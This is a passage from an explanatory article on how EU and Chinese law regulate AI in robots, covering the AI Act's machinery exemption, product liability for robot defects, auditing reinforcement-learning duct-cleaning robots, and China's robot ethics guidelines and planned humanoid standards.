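Article 2(2) of the amended Act exempts AI only where it is high-risk as part of a Section B product. AI that is high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as monitoring workers or identifying people at a distance, should therefore stay under the Act even inside a robot. The examples below assume that each system meets the Act's other conditions.

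| Robot and function | Main source of requirements for the AI | Date |
|---|---|---|
| A delivery robot detects people and brakes | Machinery Regulation | By 2 August 2028 |
| A warehouse humanoid rates the performance of its human colleagues | AI Act, because of the use | 2 December 2027 |
| A police robot identifies passers-by by their faces | AI Act, because of the use | 2 December 2027 |
| A surgical robot guides an incision | AI Act and medical device law | 2 August 2028 |
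| A self-driving car brakes for a cyclist | Vehicle approval law | Depends on future vehicle rules |

One machine can fall under several laws. The humanoid's braking system would come under the Machinery Regulation and its performance ratings under the AI Act. If the humanoid talks to people, the Act's separate duty to tell them they are dealing with an AI system should apply to its speech software.

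Medical devices remain in Section A. According to Sidley's *The EU AI Act's Machinery Exemption*, a law firm's analysis of surgical robots, the classification of AI functions in hybrid products is still uncertain, so their makers may find the extra time valuable. They may also get some relief later, since the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where it will limit the AI Act's requirements because a Section A law already offers equal protection.

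Older designs get a longer exemption. A manufacturer that has sold one unit of a high-risk model before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements. A significant change to the design ends the exemption. Because robots get frequent software updates, how long the exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

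### The argument over duplicate rules

Manufacturers' associations, notably the German machinery federation VDMA, had pressed for the change. They wanted to avoid the double assessment that EUROGIP describes, in which the maker of a robot with an AI system for avoiding collisions might have had to assess that system under the AI Act and then again as part of the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. A second procedure that only repeats the first adds cost without making anyone safer. The two laws might also have come to conflict in their details.

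This is a good argument for a single procedure, but the AI Act already partly provided for one. Recital 37 of the amending regulation notes that manufacturers could build the assessment of AI risks into their existing risk and quality management. The Commission also has to publish guidance on this by August 2027. The legislators could have waited to see whether that was enough. Instead, the machinery amendment came at short notice and was contentious for a long time, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a notice from KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standardisation.

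The European Trade Union Confederation has campaigned against the EU's series of omnibus laws, which it regards as deregulation at workers' expense. Supporters of the laws can cite *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary which holds that the protection "is not dropped, it is relocated". That fairly describes most of the manufacturer's duties, but not the employer's. Article 26 of the AI Act requires employers to inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, and to assign its oversight to competent people. This article no longer applies to AI that is high-risk only as part of a machine, and the Commission does not have to carry it over. The Machinery Regulation mainly covers what manufacturers do, so it isn't an obvious place for such duties.

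A 1989 EU directive already obliges employers to consult workers on how new technology will affect their health and safety, but a warehouse worker whose employer brings in humanoids has lost a specific right to be told about the AI. Workers and bystanders also lose the right to complain under Article 85 of the AI Act, which lets anyone who suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority but doesn't apply to these systems. General EU law still requires such authorities to have procedures for following up complaints.

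It is also unclear how much of the AI Act's concern with discrimination will remain, because the Commission has to write "health and safety requirements". A detector that overlooks people in wheelchairs is plainly a safety problem, but a shop robot that serves some customers more slowly because of their accent doesn't injure anyone. On balance, the industry's case justifies sparing manufacturers a second assessment, but not releasing employers from their duty to inform workers, which duplicated little in the Machinery Regulation.

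### The new Product Liability Directive

If a car hits the wheelchair user while the robot blocks the ramp, a market surveillance authority can order a recall but can't award compensation. Directive (EU) 2024/2853, the new Product Liability Directive, gives injured people a claim against the manufacturer. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still cover robots sold earlier.

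Liability is strict, but the injured person still has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between the two. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

The directive treats software as a product, so the supplier of a robot's AI model may be liable as well as the robot's manufacturer. Sidley points out that such a claim can succeed even if the system complies with the AI Act. A manufacturer is also liable for defects caused by updates under its control and for failing to provide an update needed for safety, so it can't defend itself by showing that the robot was safe when it left the factory.

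Proving a defect is usually the hardest part of a liability claim. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) uses the example of robots that clean pedestrian streets. An employee in a control centre assigns areas to several robots and monitors them. Each robot has separate AI systems for finding litter, working out its position, detecting obstacles and planning its path. Someone run over by one of these robots can hardly know which system failed.

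The directive helps in two ways. If the claim is plausible, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. The court must also presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule that was meant to prevent this kind of harm.
- An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.

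If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

*Valid Compliance Evidence for Fleets of Autonomous Robots* argues that EU law now attaches a legal consequence to missing evidence of how a machine behaved, and specifies a component that would produce such evidence. That consequence ought to influence design, but the incentive to fit a recorder may be weaker than this suggests, because a court can order a company to disclose only what it has. If a robot never recorded why it stopped, the manufacturer has not withheld anything, and the claimant may have to rely on the rule about complexity. But the manufacturer would then have no log with which to defend itself, so recording too little is risky even for an honest company.

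The directive applies to manufacturers and others in the supply chain, so a delivery company that merely operates the robots is normally liable only under national law. If the wheelchair user sues the manufacturer alone, they can't use the directive to obtain the delivery company's record of how long its supervisor took to respond. A claim also requires damage of a kind the directive covers, such as physical injury, medically recognised psychological injury or damaged property, and two frightening minutes in the road would probably not qualify.

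### Auditing robots in hospital ventilation ducts

An audit checks a system against stated criteria and can find a fault before anyone has to go to court. It is not obvious how to audit a robot against a law written mostly with software in mind. *Assessing High-Risk Systems* (2025) finds that the EU lacks a systematic way to verify compliance with the AI Act. The paper proposes matching each duty to a control or a test, applied to the data, the model, the company's processes or the finished product.

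*Auditing a Robotic System for the AI Act* (Lucaj, Bok and van der Smagt, 2026) develops a framework of this kind for robots and tries it on machines that clean ventilation systems in EU hospitals. These robots rely on reinforcement learning. Their developers let a model try many actions and reward it when the outcome is good, rather than showing it the correct movements.

The framework turns legal duties such as risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale into audit criteria that cover the robot's whole life. The criteria below are invented examples for a duct-cleaning robot.

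| Duty | Possible criterion | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | The robot cannot loosen a filter and blow dust into a ward | Trials in a real duct with a particle counter at the outlet |
| Human oversight | Staff can stop the robot and retrieve it when it is out of sight | A drill in which the connection fails halfway along a duct |
| Monitoring after sale | The manufacturer learns of every case in which the robot gets stuck | A comparison of the hospital's records with the manufacturer's |

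Lucaj and colleagues found that an audit supports compliance and improves the system if it starts early. An earlier project suggests that this is partly because auditors need records that must be made during development. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) describes an audit of the vision system of GARMI, a research robot that assists elderly people. Its designers had carried out a substantial ethical analysis, but the project had kept too few records of its data and models for anyone to audit the whole system. The audit did identify what the team needed to document for the next attempt.

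Several parties shared responsibility for the duct-cleaning robots, and the learned control software was opaque. The AI Act, the Machinery Regulation and rules specific to the setting all applied, with no harmonised standards to connect them. Lucaj and colleagues therefore recommend fitting the audit to the context instead of using one checklist for every system.

Their most important finding is that evidence of compliance from simulation doesn't guarantee safety in the physical world. Reinforcement learning needs so many attempts that developers usually run most of them on a computer, and much of the evidence of compliance comes from there too. Existing audit methods don't handle this well because they were designed for software and supervised learning. In supervised learning, a model learns from examples with known answers, and an auditor can test it on similar examples that developers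 have set aside.

Some invented figures show how large the error can be. Suppose the robot completes 10,000 simulated runs without getting stuck. Statistically, its failure rate in the simulator is then probably below 0.03%. Now suppose that 5% of real ducts have dented joints, which the simulator leaves out, and that the robot gets stuck in a fifth of those. The real failure rate is

0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01,

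or 1%, more than 30 times the apparent limit. A million further simulated runs would not reveal the problem. About 300 runs in a representative sample of real ducts would have a 95% chance of revealing it, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Even results within the simulator may be wrong. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) examined the programs that decide whether a simulated robot has completed a task. It found that some of them were faulty, and that repairing them changed the success rates of already released models. An auditor should therefore ask how the simulator detects success, and watch some of the runs.

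A single case can't show that the framework would work for a humanoid or a delivery fleet, or that audited robots cause fewer accidents. The work should still be useful after the EU's amendment, though, because the Commission has to carry over the duties on risk management, oversight and monitoring that Lucaj and colleagues turned into criteria. It would be sensible for the delegated act to state how much of the evidence must come from physical trials.

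### China's research guidelines

On 30 November 2026, China's Ministry of Science and Technology issued ethics guidelines for the research and development of intelligent robots, which apply even earlier, starting with research. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots should carry a prominent marker identifying them as robots, and must not imitate humans in ways that make people think they are human. Developers should also provide a way for people to take control and to pause, adjust or end an operation.

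*我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (温, 2026), a Chinese-language report from the same news agency, describes the ethics guidance in more detail. If a robot keeps learning and adapting its behaviour, its developers should define which decisions it may take alone and at which points a human must confirm, and keep the robot within what people can supervise as it learns. Developers of companion robots should assess how hard it would be for a user to end the relationship, and build in a way to do so. They must not optimise a robot for longer use or stronger emotional attachment.

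The rule on optimisation reaches unusually far into the design because it concerns what developers reward during training. Developers can add a label or a stop button to a finished robot, but they may have to retrain a model that was trained to keep a lonely person talking. An inspector would need access to the training objectives to check compliance. Even then, a developer could reward something that tends to go with attachment, such as the number of conversations a week.

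*释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (刘, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, reports that under the guidelines, developers should repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, an increase in autonomy or a move to a new setting. If necessary, an ethics committee reviews the project again. Gong Ke, a member of the committee that drafted the guidelines, told the newspaper that research should be traceable and auditable.

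Guidelines are weaker than laws, but China's 2023 ethics review rules bind research institutions and companies. They require outside experts to re-examine certain projects, including highly autonomous decision systems used where there are risks to safety or health. An ethics committee can therefore delay some robot projects. But it often belongs to the institution whose project it reviews, which makes it less independent than a regulator or a court.

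### Nine planned standards for humanoids

Mandatory standards would have more force. On 2 December 2026, China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced plans to draft nine national standards for humanoid robots, including one each on ethical design, electrical safety and mechanical safety. The public can comment on the plans from 3 to 9 December. None of the standards is binding yet, and their contents may change.

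*我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) describes what the ethics standard is meant to contain. While switched on, a humanoid would have to keep reminding people that it is a robot. It would need the user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact, and a single control to switch off its emotional mode. It would protect private settings automatically, encrypt biometric data and delete data after a set time. Each robot would also have a unique code that nobody can alter, and its data would have to be permanently destroyed when it is scrapped.

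Several of these ideas appeared in an official report in October. According to *China veröffentlicht Bericht über ethische Governance für verkörperte KI* (陈, 2026), the report sorted the risks of embodied AI into five levels by the severity of the possible consequences and called for clear responsibilities at every stage from design to disposal. An official at the China Electronics Standardization Institute announced at the time that work on national standards would speed up.

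The public could use the unique code to identify the responsible company only if they can read it and look it up in a register. Someone who lives with a humanoid may soon stop noticing the constant reminder, and a person with dementia might find it distressing. The drafters could make the reminder depend on who is present, but the robot would then have to recognise people, which conflicts with the aim of collecting less data.

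### What each regime demands and who can enforce it

EU law sets the goal and allows a manufacturer to depart from a harmonised standard, whereas in China nobody may make, import or sell a product that fails a mandatory standard. The Chinese approach gives designers more certainty and makes inspectors' work simpler, but a mistake in the standard binds every manufacturer until it is revised.

| Regime | What it demands of the design | Who can enforce it | Status in December 2026 |
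|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Risks removed by design where possible, and remote supervision of autonomous mobile machines where relevant | Notified bodies for some machines before sale, national authorities afterwards | Applies from 20 January 2027, AI requirements due by August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, for robots it still covers | Risk management, suitable data, logs and human oversight | National authorities, with notified bodies for some systems | High-risk requirements apply from December 2027 or August 2028 |
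| EU Product Liability Directive | No fixed features, but the manufacturer pays for harm from defects | The injured person, in court | Covers products sold after 9 December 2026 |
| China's research guidelines | Identification as a robot, human takeover, no optimisation for attachment | Mainly ethics committees | Issued on 30 November 2026 |
| China's planned humanoid standards | Probably constant identification, an off switch for emotional mode and a permanent code | Market regulators, once the standards are in force | Consultation on the plans until 9 December 2026 |

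The liability directive is the only regime in the table that a person can enforce directly, and only after suffering damage. Under the others, the wheelchair user can report the robot to an authority but can't make the authority order a redesign. Authorities also have to choose among thousands of products, and a robot that blocks ramps without injuring anyone is unlikely to be a priority.

People may have more influence while officials are still writing the requirements. The Commission normally publishes a draft delegated act for four weeks of public comment, and China has allowed one week for comments on its plans. An organisation of disabled people could use the European consultation to ask for a rule that a mobile robot must not stop where it traps someone in traffic. Industry associations will have staff to read the draft, but the disability organisation may first have to find out that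 a machinery law governs how robots behave on ramps.
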